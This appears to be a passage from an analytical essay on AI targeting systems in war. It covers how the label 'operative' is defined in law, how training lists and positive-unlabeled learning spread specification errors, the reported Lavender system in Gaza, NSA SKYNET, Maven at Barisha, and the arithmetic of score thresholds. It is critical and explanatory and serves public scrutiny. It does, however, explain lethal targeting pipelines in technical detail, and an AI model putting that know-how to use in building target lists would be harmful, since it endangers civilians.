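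| Financier | Protected, because money only builds capacity | Unsettled: a finance officer inside the group may count as a member, while an outside donor may not | Protected if he gives only general financial support |
| Police officer | Protected while he deals with ordinary crime, but a target if his role includes fighting | Unsettled where the armed group runs the police, although ordinary policing is not a direct part | Unsettled: his acts matter more than his employer, but the court set no rule for police |
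| Civil defense worker | Protected while he rescues civilians or puts out fires | Unsettled if the group runs the service, although impartial humanitarian help is not a direct part | Probably protected, since rescue work is not an attack on anyone |
| Oil refinery | Target if it fuels the group's forces and its loss gives a definite advantage, but not for revenue alone | Target on either ground, though the revenue ground is unsettled among states | Unsettled: the judgment concerns people, not objects |

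The police and civil defense rows matter in practice because reports from Gaza say the military's software listed both groups. Protocol I also gives civil defense workers special protection, which they lose only if they commit harmful acts outside their proper tasks and ignore a warning.

In the earlier example of a list of 1,000 people, the share wrongly listed also depends on which test is applied to the 200 office staff. The ICRC would hold that the law protects clerks who take no part in attacks, which would make 25 percent of the list wrong. A broad reading of the American test would allow the staff to be counted as members because of their work, which would reduce the share to 5 percent.

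### Narrow or broad

The argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could include nearly everyone. In a modern war, much of the population grows food, pays taxes or repairs roads that soldiers use. Melzer argues that a standard such as "materially facilitating harm" would remove protection from large parts of the population. A broad standard also makes mistakes more likely, because association is weaker evidence of a threat than fighting. A man seen with fighters may only be a brother or customer of one of them.

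The main argument for a broad definition is parity. A state's army cook is a lawful target, so it seems unfair to protect an insurgent group's cook who supports people shooting at that army. A group could also exploit a narrow rule by keeping its bomb-makers away from the attacks. The Department of Defense warns that under such a rule a fighter who farms by day would have more protection than a soldier, which would put real farmers at greater risk.

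Both sides accept some of this reasoning. Melzer himself uses the parity argument to explain why full-time fighters should not regain protection every night. The two sides disagree over how far parity extends, and the American position is weaker when applied to people who supply an armed group. Civilian contractors and officials who feed and supply a state's troops keep their protection from attack, but Just Security notes that the manual lacks a clear exception for people who do the same for an armed group, so it can expose them to attack. Parity is therefore a good argument for allowing attacks on someone who builds bombs every day under a commander's orders, but it gives little support for attacking a woman who sells the group bread.

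The available data may lead developers to use the broader definition, whatever lawyers prefer. Phone and travel records can show that two people are in contact, but they seldom show what one does for the other. A definition based on association is therefore easier to turn into labels than one based on a person's function, but that does not make it legally correct.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

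Even with an agreed definition, a commander may not know whether a particular man meets it. Article 50 of Protocol I requires forces to consider a person a civilian when in doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them for military action.

States differ in how cautiously they apply the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Britain applies it only when there is "substantial doubt," and Norwegian doctrine calls for weighing the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The United States long rejected the presumption. Its 2016 manual stated that customary law contained no such rule, and that adopting one would demand unrealistic certainty and encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

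In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The official announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, presented the change as a fuller account of what the law requires when forces decide whether a target is lawful.

Some military lawyers think this was a mistake. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that it could endanger both groups. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts object that the new wording goes further than Protocol I, because its presumption applies from the outset and not only when doubt arises. They fear that soldiers will hesitate under fire. They also note that the drafters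 of Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered," partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. They consider it unsettled whether customary law contains a presumption.

The worry about hesitation is serious for a soldier who has two seconds to decide, but much less so for analysts who prepare a target list over days and have time to check the name of a sleeping man again. Just Security similarly argues that attacks based on membership normally leave time to verify a person's status.

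The rule tells a commander what to do when he is unsure whether a man is the group's cook or one of its gunmen, but it offers little help when he knows the man is a cook and lawyers disagree about whether cooks may be attacked. A program that assigns the man a 95 percent chance of being an "operative" does not reduce this legal doubt, because whoever wrote the label definition had already decided whether "operative" includes cooks.

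### Widening a category by designation

A government can also enlarge a category by renaming the people in it. Since early September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that they say carry drugs, as documented in *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels* (Ceder and Sullivan, 2025). By December 1, 2026, the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). The Trump administration calls the people aboard "narco-terrorists." It had designated several cartels as terrorist organizations, and in the fall of 2025 it told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with cartels. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) calls those killed in the first year civilians.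 The two descriptions lead to different bodies of law. The ICRC considers organized violence that falls short of an armed conflict a matter for law enforcement, whether officials call the perpetrators terrorists, pirates or gangsters. Even in a real armed conflict, smuggling drugs to raise money would be closer to financing a group than to fighting for it. Before the change of label, the usual response to a suspected smuggler at sea was to stop the boat and arrest him.

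## From a definition to training examples

Whoever compiles the training examples decides in practice what a label covers, because the program learns from those examples and never receives the definition. An official may define an operative as a member of a group's military wing, but the program gets only a list of people and some data about each of them. If the list includes people the official did not mean, the program will look for more people like them.

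### Compiling the list

In February 2023 the head of the AI center in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told a conference how his staff use a tool to find suspects. He was identified only as Colonel Yoav. The Jerusalem Post reported that they take "original subgroups," work out each member's close personal contacts, calculate relevant features, rank the results and determine thresholds. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, the starting point was a list of "previously incriminated people," meaning people intelligence officers had already judged to be militants. The colonel said the tool took seconds to do what had taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

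The definition enters at the first of these steps, when someone chooses the subgroup. They have to find enough known members for the program to learn from, and the quickest source is usually an existing list, such as a captured membership roll, a ministry payroll or a file of former prisoners. Each list follows the definition its compiler used for their own purpose at the time. A prison file, for example, can accurately record whom an army detained but include people who were not fighters. Human Rights Watch notes that in the West Bank the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups or identifying with them. It warns that using similarly broad definitions in training data would put more civilians at risk, though it does not claim to know that any Israeli tool learned from them.

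The compiler also has to choose a date, because a roll from five years ago includes people who have since left. Someone then has to attach data to each name, and the data may belong to another person. If a fighter gave his phone to his brother, the training example pairs the fighter's name and correct label with the brother's calls, so the program learns how the brother behaves.

### What the program learns from the list

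Suppose technicians want 1,000 examples of operatives. They have files on only 800 fighters, so they add 200 rescue workers employed by the government the armed group runs. One feature in the data is whether a person phones the ambulance dispatch center every day. Two percent of the fighters do, compared with 90 percent of the rescue workers and 1 percent of the whole population.

If the technicians had used only fighters as examples, daily calls to the ambulance dispatch center would be a weak sign, twice as common among the examples as in the population. With the rescue workers included, 196 of the 1,000 examples make these calls, so the calls are about 20 times as common among "operatives" as among everyone else. Training gives weight to whatever separates the examples from the rest, so calling the dispatcher daily now raises a person's score sharply. This raises the scores of the 200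 rescue workers and their colleagues, but also of nurses and of taxi drivers who take the wounded to hospital, although nobody labeled a nurse or a taxi driver as an operative.

Random errors do much less damage. If the 200 extra people were ordinary residents whom the technicians had included by accident, about two of them would make daily calls, and the feature would stay as weak as before. Random errors mostly reduce the difference between the examples and the population. With a specification error, the labelers follow a rule that repeatedly adds the same kind of person to the list, and the program learns that pattern. Knowing that 20 percent of a training set is wrong is therefore little help in judging the harm without also knowing who was wrongly included.

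### People without a label

A spam filter learns from both spam and messages that staff have marked as genuine. An army has a list of known members of an armed group but rarely a list of confirmed civilians, because analysts seldom investigate people in order to clear them. Everyone else in the data is unlabeled. Training a model on such data is called positive-unlabeled learning. Human Rights Watch reports that the tool in Colonel Yoav's talk used this technique, and thinks it likely that Gospel uses it for buildings.

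An unlabeled person may be a civilian or a member whom nobody has noticed, and the army is searching the data because it expects to find some of those members. Human Rights Watch describes the two groups as "labeled (positive) and unlabeled (negative) data," which confuses a lack of information with a finding. The mistake is easy to make because some programs do treat the unlabeled group as negative in their calculations. *Positive unlabeled learning for building recommender systems in a parliamentary setting* (2024) describes methods that treat unlabeled cases as negative examples with some errors mixed in. Other methods first pick out the unlabeled cases that look least like the known members and train on these as "reliable" negatives. One way to choose them is to hide a few known members among the unlabeled cases as "spies" and see how the program scores the spies. Even a reliable negative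 is only a statistical guess, since nobody has looked into the person's life.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 men, 150 are fighters. A chat group includes 100 of the men, 60 of them fighters, and the other 900 men include 90 fighters. Analysts have identified a third of the fighters both inside and outside the group, so they have labeled 20 men in it and 30 outside it. If a program counts unlabeled men as civilians, fighters will make up 20 percent of the group and about 3 percent of the other men in its training data, whereas the true shares are 60 and 10 percent.

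Both figures are one third of the true probabilities. The chance that a man with certain features has a label equals the chance that he is a member multiplied by *c*, the share of members whom analysts have already labeled. Here *c* is one third. The program ranks the two groups correctly, and anyone who knew *c* could correct the scores by dividing by it. But nobody can calculate *c* from the labels alone, because nobody knows how many members remain undiscovered.

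The correction also works only if analysts were equally likely to have found every kind of fighter. Suppose they had watched the chat group closely and identified 45 of its 60 fighters, but only 9 of the 90 outside it. The labels would then cover 45 percent of the men in the group and 1 percent of the others. Men in the group would appear 45 times as likely as the others to be fighters, when they are really six times as likely. No single correction fixes both figures, so the program would direct analysts back to the kind of person they were already watching.

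*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) addresses a related problem, in which the known members differ from those the program has to find. This problem may have arisen in Gaza. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, whom the military then wanted software to find. A program trained on prewar files would have learned mainly from men important enough to have a file. War also changes how civilians behave. They flee, borrow phones and lose touch with relatives, so peacetime differences between them and operatives may no longer hold.

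The technique can rank people usefully when the labeled members resemble the undiscovered ones, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh in concluding that it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork." But the criticism holds for each individual result. Every new name on the list comes from the unlabeled group, and the data cannot show whether that person is an undiscovered member or a civilian who resembles one. Finding out requires a separate investigation. Until then, the law of war requires forces to consider the person a civilian if they are in doubt.

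### Who was in Lavender's training data

The fullest account of a training set for targeting people comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister site Local Call. It rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, which published its own article. The two articles draw on the same testimony, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

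According to the officers, the first change was to policy. In earlier wars, the military used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby, and analysts built a detailed case against each one. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the military applied the term to every operative in Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, too many for analysts to investigate by hand, so the military turned to software.

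In this account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives and rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 based on those characteristics. Four of the officers said it marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, commanders allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

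A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defense workers, as well as employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He was troubled less by their legal status than by what the program would learn from them. He argued that even someone who thought they deserved to die should worry that the program would learn how civilians communicate and apply those patterns to everyone else. The ambulance example above shows the same problem.

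Another officer, whom +972 calls B., said the number of people on the list kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is." When the definition was broader, he said, the lists filled with civil defense personnel and police officers. He objected that these people helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers, and that it would be a shame to waste bombs on them. A third source, who was critical of the system, called the boundary vague and asked whether an operative included someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left it.

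"The bar" could mean several things. If officers lowered the threshold, the program would keep the same ranking and list people further down it. If the data team changed the examples and retrained the program, the ranking itself would change, and a police officer could rise above a man who had previously ranked higher. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests a third possibility, a search in which people choose the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds everyone who has them. B. also said that the military attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, so at least one kind of change was to the threshold. His remark about a broader definition may describe that change or a second one. If civil defense workers were already among the examples, a lower threshold alone could have brought more of them onto the list.

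The claim about the training data comes from a single anonymous source. B.'s account gives it some support, because he describes results that such training data would produce. But rescue workers might have scored highly for other reasons, such as having relatives in Hamas or phoning the same government offices as its members.

The figure of 37,000 does not show whether Lavender marked the right people. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described a classified military intelligence database that names 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said the names came from the groups' own captured documents, which the journalists could not verify. If Israel's estimate of the two groups is roughly right, a list of 37,000 is not obviously too long, but it could still contain the wrong people.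 Only a name-by-name comparison of the two lists would show how many people marked by Lavender also appear in the groups' records, and nobody outside the military has been able to make one.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF denied much of this. In an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist." It described Lavender, and still describes it, as a database that supports analysts, not a list of people forces may attack.

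The IDF's longer statement, updated in October 2026, also says that staff regularly update the database and verify its contents. Commanders must assess each strike individually, and the procedures forbid strikes by category. JUSTICE (2026) adds that suggested targets go to a "Target Room," where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise them before a commander decides.

The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's talk fourteen months earlier. He described a tool that uses a list of known dangerous people to find others, and +972 says the slides show it rating other Palestinians by their similarity to militants. The two statements could both be true if that tool was not Lavender, or if the military regards a rating as a suggestion to an analyst rather than a prediction. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on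 the same technology. The 2026 statement makes a narrower denial, that the tools "autonomously select" targets, and omits the earlier sentence about prediction.

The military also said that its legal policy did not change during the war. That can be true even if the officers are right, because the rule it cites has always allowed attacks on any member of an armed group's military wing, and the officers describe commanders who had used that permission sparingly and then began to use it widely. But the rule as the military states it does not cover civil defense workers as a group. If the source is right about the training data, the people who built the program used a broader definition than the one in the military's procedures.

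Neither statement addresses that allegation. The military says its tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already "categorized," but it does not explain what the categories were or whether any of them included ministry staff.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argues that the two sides' accounts are largely compatible. The military describes what the tools are for and how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure in the first weeks. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were available at any one time to review them. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review and that claims from unnamed sources call for extreme caution. The objection about lawyers is fair, but it doesn't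 explain how intelligence analysts could have examined each person carefully at that pace, though they may have approved some of the targets before the war.

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, cautions that reporting on the system is very limited and hard to verify. Her later Lieber Institute post, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, argues that widening the definition, if it happened as reported, undermined the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Most of the attention has gone to how carefully officers reviewed the names, but careful review does not necessarily correct a broad definition. An analyst who confirms that a man works for the Internal Security Ministry will approve him as a target if ministry staff count as operatives and reject him if they do not.

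Fairly ordinary evidence could resolve the question, including the instructions given to the people who chose the examples, the number of examples from each organization, and the date of each change. The military could disclose much of this to an inspector with a security clearance without naming any suspect.

### How a list can be 90 percent right and 36 percent right

According to +972, the officers' figure of 90 percent accuracy came from checking people's "affiliation with Hamas," a phrase that could include a great many people who do not fight. An invented example shows how much can depend on such a phrase.

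In a hypothetical case, a broad definition of "operative" covers 25,000 people: 10,000 fighters and 15,000 police officers, clerks and rescue workers. The system lists 20,000 people, of whom 18,000 fit this definition, so the list is 90 percent correct. An official then adopts a narrow definition that covers only the fighters, who are 40 percent of the 25,000. If they are also 40 percent of the 18,000, the list includes 7,200 fighters, and the same list is 36 percent correct under the narrow definition.

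The model did not change; it used the same examples and produced the same names. The table compares the two definitions, assuming a population of one million.

| Measure | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| People the definition covers | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Listed people who fit it | 18,000 | 7,200 |
| Share of the list that is right | 90 percent | 36 percent |
| Wrong share of the list | 10 percent | 64 percent |
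| Share of the category that the system found | 72 percent | 72 percent |
| False-positive rate | 0.2 percent | 1.3 percent |

An official who reads only the rows for the share of the category found and the false-positive rate could miss that most of the people on the list are not fighters. The system finds 72 percent of the category under either definition. The false-positive rate rises to 1.3 percent, which still sounds small because it is the 12,800 people wrongly listed as a share of the 990,000 people who are not fighters.

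The assumption that the system lists fighters in proportion could be wrong in either direction. Fighters may be easier to find than clerks because they are in contact with known commanders, or harder to find because they avoid phones. If the system found all 10,000 fighters, they would make up half of the list of 20,000. If it instead found all 15,000 police officers, clerks and rescue workers, only 3,000 of the 18,000 would be fighters, which is 15 percent of the full list. By the narrow definition, then, between 15 and 50 percent of the list is right, however the system treats fighters.

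A system that listed all 25,000 people under the broad definition and nobody else would be 100 percent right by that definition and 40 percent right by the narrow one. To do better by the narrow definition, the technicians would have to remove the police officers, clerks and rescue workers from the examples and retrain it.

The example does not show which definition is lawful. Under a broad reading of the American test, the correct figure would be between 36 and 90 percent. The example also does not estimate Lavender's real performance, because nobody has published how many of the people it marked were fighters.

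### When approvals become new examples

A system can be retrained using analysts' decisions to approve or reject names as labels. Colonel Yoav included "intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm" among his steps, and he said his unit updated its systems 150 times during ten days of fighting in May 2021. This documents some kind of feedback for the 2021 tool. No public evidence shows that approved Lavender recommendations became training examples, so what follows is an inference about what would happen if they did.

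Feedback can improve a system. When an analyst investigates a name and finds that the man is a schoolteacher, the program gains a confirmed example of a civilian, which it previously lacked. With enough such rejections, it could learn to distinguish teachers from fighters.

The benefit depends on what the analyst checks. The officers who spoke to +972 described a single check, whether the suspect was male. Approval based on that check adds no new evidence that he belongs to Hamas. If the training data then labels him a confirmed operative, the program is learning from its own prediction.

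The invented example shows how quickly this could fix a definition in place. Suppose the technicians began with 2,000 people whom analysts had labeled by hand under the broad definition, including 800 fighters. The system lists 20,000 new people, hurried analysts approve them all, and every approval becomes a training example. The training set now has 22,000 people, about nine in ten of whom came from the system's list. Those 20,000 include the 2,000 people who did not fit even the broad definition.

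A year later a new legal adviser decides that only fighters count. The technicians delete the 1,200 people who were not fighters from the original 2,000 examples, but they leave in the approved names. The training set now holds 20,800 people, of whom 8,000, or 38 percent, are fighters. Despite the new definition, the program will keep recommending roughly the same mixture of people as before.

Omissions also build up. The first list missed 2,800 of the 10,000 fighters. Nobody reviewed them, so they stayed in the unlabeled group, and a program that treats that group as mostly civilian will count their habits as evidence that someone is a civilian. Each round of training then makes fighters like them harder to find and people who resemble the first examples easier to find. This is one way the loop Bode and Bhila warned about could begin without any analyst intending it.

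Records of the dead could also feed back into the training data. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." The magazine reported that a battalion in Rafah had listed as terrorists about 100 people it killed, though an officer testified that all but two were unarmed. An unarmed person could still have been a fighter, but this kind of record is not evidence that he was. Training on such records would create the same problem as training on the American counts of unidentified men killed in strikes.

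An army can avoid much of this by recording where each label came from. The military intelligence database of 47,653 names lists a specific piece of intelligence with the name of every operative the army is sure it has killed, according to a source who knows the database. If training examples had the same kind of record, technicians could separate names backed by independent evidence from names an analyst approved because the program had suggested them, and leave the second group out of the next training set. When the definition changed, they could also find every example labeled under the old one.

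## Proxy features and score thresholds

Users of a targeting program want to know whom they may lawfully attack, but no database records that. The program instead predicts something that has been recorded, such as whether an intelligence officer has named a person as a militant. This substitute is called a proxy label. The program bases its prediction on traits such as the person's phone records, which are usually substitutes too and are called proxy features. A weak proxy feature causes classification errors, but a bad proxy label is a specification error, which testing the program against that label cannot reveal.

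### Predicting cost instead of illness

A well-known study of a proxy label, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial program that helps American hospitals choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted each patient's costs for the following year, because insurance records show costs precisely and sick people usually cost more.

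The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The program's label was cost, and by that measure it treated the two groups almost equally. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust keep people away from doctors. A program that predicted cost accurately therefore had to underestimate how sick Black patients were. The program did not use race as a feature, so the problem could not have been fixed by removing it.

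The researchers then trained three new programs that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21 percent when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Each program also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label. When the manufacturer tried a label that combined cost with health, the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score shrank by 84 percent.

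Human review did little to correct for the label. Doctors looked at patients' files along with the scores before deciding whom to enroll, and 19.2 percent of the people enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9 percent.

The list of "previously incriminated people" that Colonel Yoav's unit started from has the same weakness as the cost data, because it partly reflects whom intelligence officers were already watching. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the scores against blood tests and diagnoses, but armies seldom have an independent record of who belongs to an armed group.

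### Traits that make someone a target

Wolf divides features into two kinds. A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes a person a lawful target. If lawyers have decided that forces may attack people carrying ammunition for an armed group, software that can detect someone doing so relies on the same fact as the lawyers. A proxy feature only tends to accompany such a fact. Even a uniform is a proxy feature, because soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the army, not for what they wear. Uniforms work well as a proxy when armies make all their soldiers wear them and civilians do not.

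Fighters who hide among civilians avoid giving such clear signs, so software has to combine weaker ones. Media reports about Gaza mention belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. In an example Wolf invented, a person who shows all of ten weak features has a 90 percent chance of belonging to the armed group, and a person who shows nine has a 75 or 80 percent chance. A feature can also count against membership. In the same example, being female reduces the chance from 90 percent to 0.1 percent.

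A calculation shows how such combinations can fail. Suppose 1 percent of a town's adults are members of an armed group, so the odds that a given adult is a member are 1 to 99. Each of three traits is eight times as common among members as among other adults: having changed phones recently, having moved, and being in a certain chat group. If the traits are unrelated among members and among non-members, the program can multiply the odds by eight for each one. An adult with all three then has odds of 512 to 99 of being a member, or a probability of about 84 percent.

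If shelling destroys part of the town, people who lose their homes often lose their phones too. The two changes then come from one event, so the second adds no new information. Even if members are still eight times as likely to have suffered that event, the program should multiply by eight only twice, which gives odds of 64 to 99 and a probability of 39 percent. The correct probability would be even lower, because shelling drives out civilians as well as fighters. A program that learned from peacetime records would still report 84 percent.

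Proxy features can also fail when a force moves the software to a new place. Bruun and Bo, on the Red Cross's law and policy blog in 2025, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy in a country where migrant workers commonly use them. A group of men with rifles may be fighters, hunters or guests at a celebration. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe software that learns what protected buildings look like from Western churches and so might not recognize a place of worship built in another style.

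Legally determinative features give an analyst something relevant to check, such as whether a man carried ammunition on Tuesday, although they can be misidentified because a crate of tools can look like a crate of ammunition on camera. When a score of 91 is based partly on a change of address, the analyst can confirm that the man moved and still know almost nothing about whether he is a fighter.

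### SKYNET and the journalist

In 2012 the US National Security Agency tested a program called SKYNET that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides. Analysts started with seven known pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards. They looked for similar behavior among about 55 million others, using 80 features, including how much each phone traveled. They ignored who had called whom because they wanted to find couriers with no recorded link to the known ones.

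To test the program, the analysts hid one of the seven pairs, trained it to distinguish the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the hidden pair. They repeated this for each pair, assuming that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that at this rate, the program would mislabel about 99,000 of 55 million people.

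The analysts then found more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers whose owners had "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 percent, or about 4,400 phones out of 55 million. The improvement is hard to interpret because the analysts chose the new examples partly by how their owners traveled, and the program also used travel to classify phones. The program was learning to find people who appeared in a report that mentioned couriers and traveled in a way that analysts found interesting, which is a proxy label for "courier."

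Seven examples are also very few, so finding or missing one changes the measured miss rate by 14 percentage points. If the seven couriers used the same routes, each would be easier to find from the others' records than a courier unconnected to them would be. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports the criticism that the agency had too little data to learn what distinguishes a terrorist.

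Among phones that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work often took him to conflict areas. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that he has "absolutely" denied this. His high score would be unsurprising even if the features worked as intended, because a reporter who covers insurgents may travel much as their couriers do.

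The analysts had some reason to think they were "on the right track." The agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, while a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average, so the program had clearly found a pattern. But this measure counts everyone the agency already suspected as a success, whether or not the suspicion was correct, and Zaidan had an entry in a US terrorism database.

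After the slides came out, some commentators suggested that SKYNET had led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* answered that it probably had not. The slides present preliminary intelligence findings, not a list of people to attack.

### A correct detection in Barisha

People can also add the hostile label after software has supplied a neutral one. On October 26, 2019, American special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men in a van, and a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand.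 Barakat says they were driving home from work at an olive press.

On this account Maven made no classification error, because the van was a vehicle. The commander of the operation said afterward that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come toward his troops. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examines the Pentagon's report, which NPR obtained by suing. According to the report, the van drove toward the compound and kept going after warning shots. Both are proxy features for hostile intent, but the second was very weak here. The shots landed about 15 meters ahead of the van, so even at 15 miles per hour the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Failing to stop in that time doesn't distinguish a determined attacker from a man who had not understood what was happening.

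A pilot took a second explosion as a sign that the van held weapons, but the Pentagon's report could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a secret annex of any intelligence that the men were combatants, and US Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. Central Command told NPR that the claims of civilian casualties were "not credible." The Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

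*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), in the version published by the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's part in the raid became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. NPR's account of the Pentagon report does not mention the software, so outsiders cannot tell how much the detection influenced the commander. He might have noticed the van without it. But the detection would count as a success in a test of how well Maven recognizes vehicles.

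### What a threshold implies

Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, and a short formula makes that judgment explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a person fits the label. Let C_FP be the cost of wrongly listing someone, a false positive, and C_FN the cost of missing someone who does fit, a false negative. Listing a person is a mistake only if he does not fit the label, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving him off the list has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Listing him is the less costly choice when

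(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which can be rearranged as

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If wrongly listing someone is nine times as bad as missing a member, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 implies that it is only four times as bad, so lowering the threshold by just 0.1 cuts the relative weight of a wrong listing by more than half. At 0.5, the two mistakes count equally.

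An officer who sets a threshold may never have thought about such a ratio, but the formula, used in reverse, gives the ratio that would justify his choice. It cannot show that the ratio is right. It also assumes that the score is a true probability, but Wolf thinks Lavender's rating from 1 to 100 probably reflected how many of the chosen features a person showed. If only 60 of every 100 people with a rating of 90 were members, listing people at that rating would imply a ratio of 1.5 to 1, not 9 to 1.

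The label definition matters just as much, because *p* is the probability that someone fits the label as defined. A strict threshold therefore cannot make up for a broad label. Suppose a man has a 95 percent chance of being an "operative" under a definition that includes police officers and clerks. If 40 percent of the people like him who fit that definition are fighters, his chance of being a fighter is 38 percent. A threshold of 0.9 still puts him on the list, and the officer who set it may believe he is being cautious. If the label covered only fighters, listing him at 38 percent would make sense only if missing a fighter were worse than wrongly listing someone who is not one.

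The expected harm of a wrong listing also depends on whether reviewers catch it. If analysts remove half of the wrong names before anyone attacks, each wrong listing does half as much harm on average. A listing error that was weighted as 9 times as harmful as a missed target is then 4.5 times as harmful, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.82. This reasoning is sound if the analysts do catch half. One Lavender user quoted in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) said he spent 20 seconds on each target and described his role as "a stamp of approval." If the people who set the threshold rely on reviewers to find mistakes, and the reviewers rely on the score, nobody is checking for the additional errors that the lower threshold allows.

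Under the formula, only a greater harm from missing a member, or a smaller harm from wrongly listing a civilian, could justify the lower threshold that the officer called B. described. A shortage of targets cannot justify it, yet one officer told The Guardian that commanders had shouted at officers to bring more targets.

Wolf treats the choice of threshold as part of the legal duty to take feasible precautions. In his example, 99 percent of people who show every chosen feature are members, but half of all members do not show every feature, so a threshold that requires all of them would miss that half. A lower threshold would find more members but also list more civilians, and he argues that a commander has to weigh the two. He adds that a very high error rate that nobody corrects could make the attacks indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful whatever the military benefit.

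*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents Lavender as a violation of humanitarian law. The title is accurate in one respect, because anyone who sets a threshold below certainty accepts in advance that some of the people listed will be civilians. But an army that uses only human analysts also knows that some of their identifications will be wrong. Whether using software is unlawful therefore depends on how many errors it makes, how many a feasible alternative would make, and what the army does to catch them.

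### Why a low error rate can produce a mostly wrong list

A program screens a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 belong to an armed group. It lists 80 percent of the members, or 8,000 people. Its false-positive rate is 1 percent, so it also lists 9,900 of the 990,000 nonmembers. About 55 percent of the 17,900 people on the list are therefore wrongly listed, although the program wrongly lists only one nonmember in a hundred.

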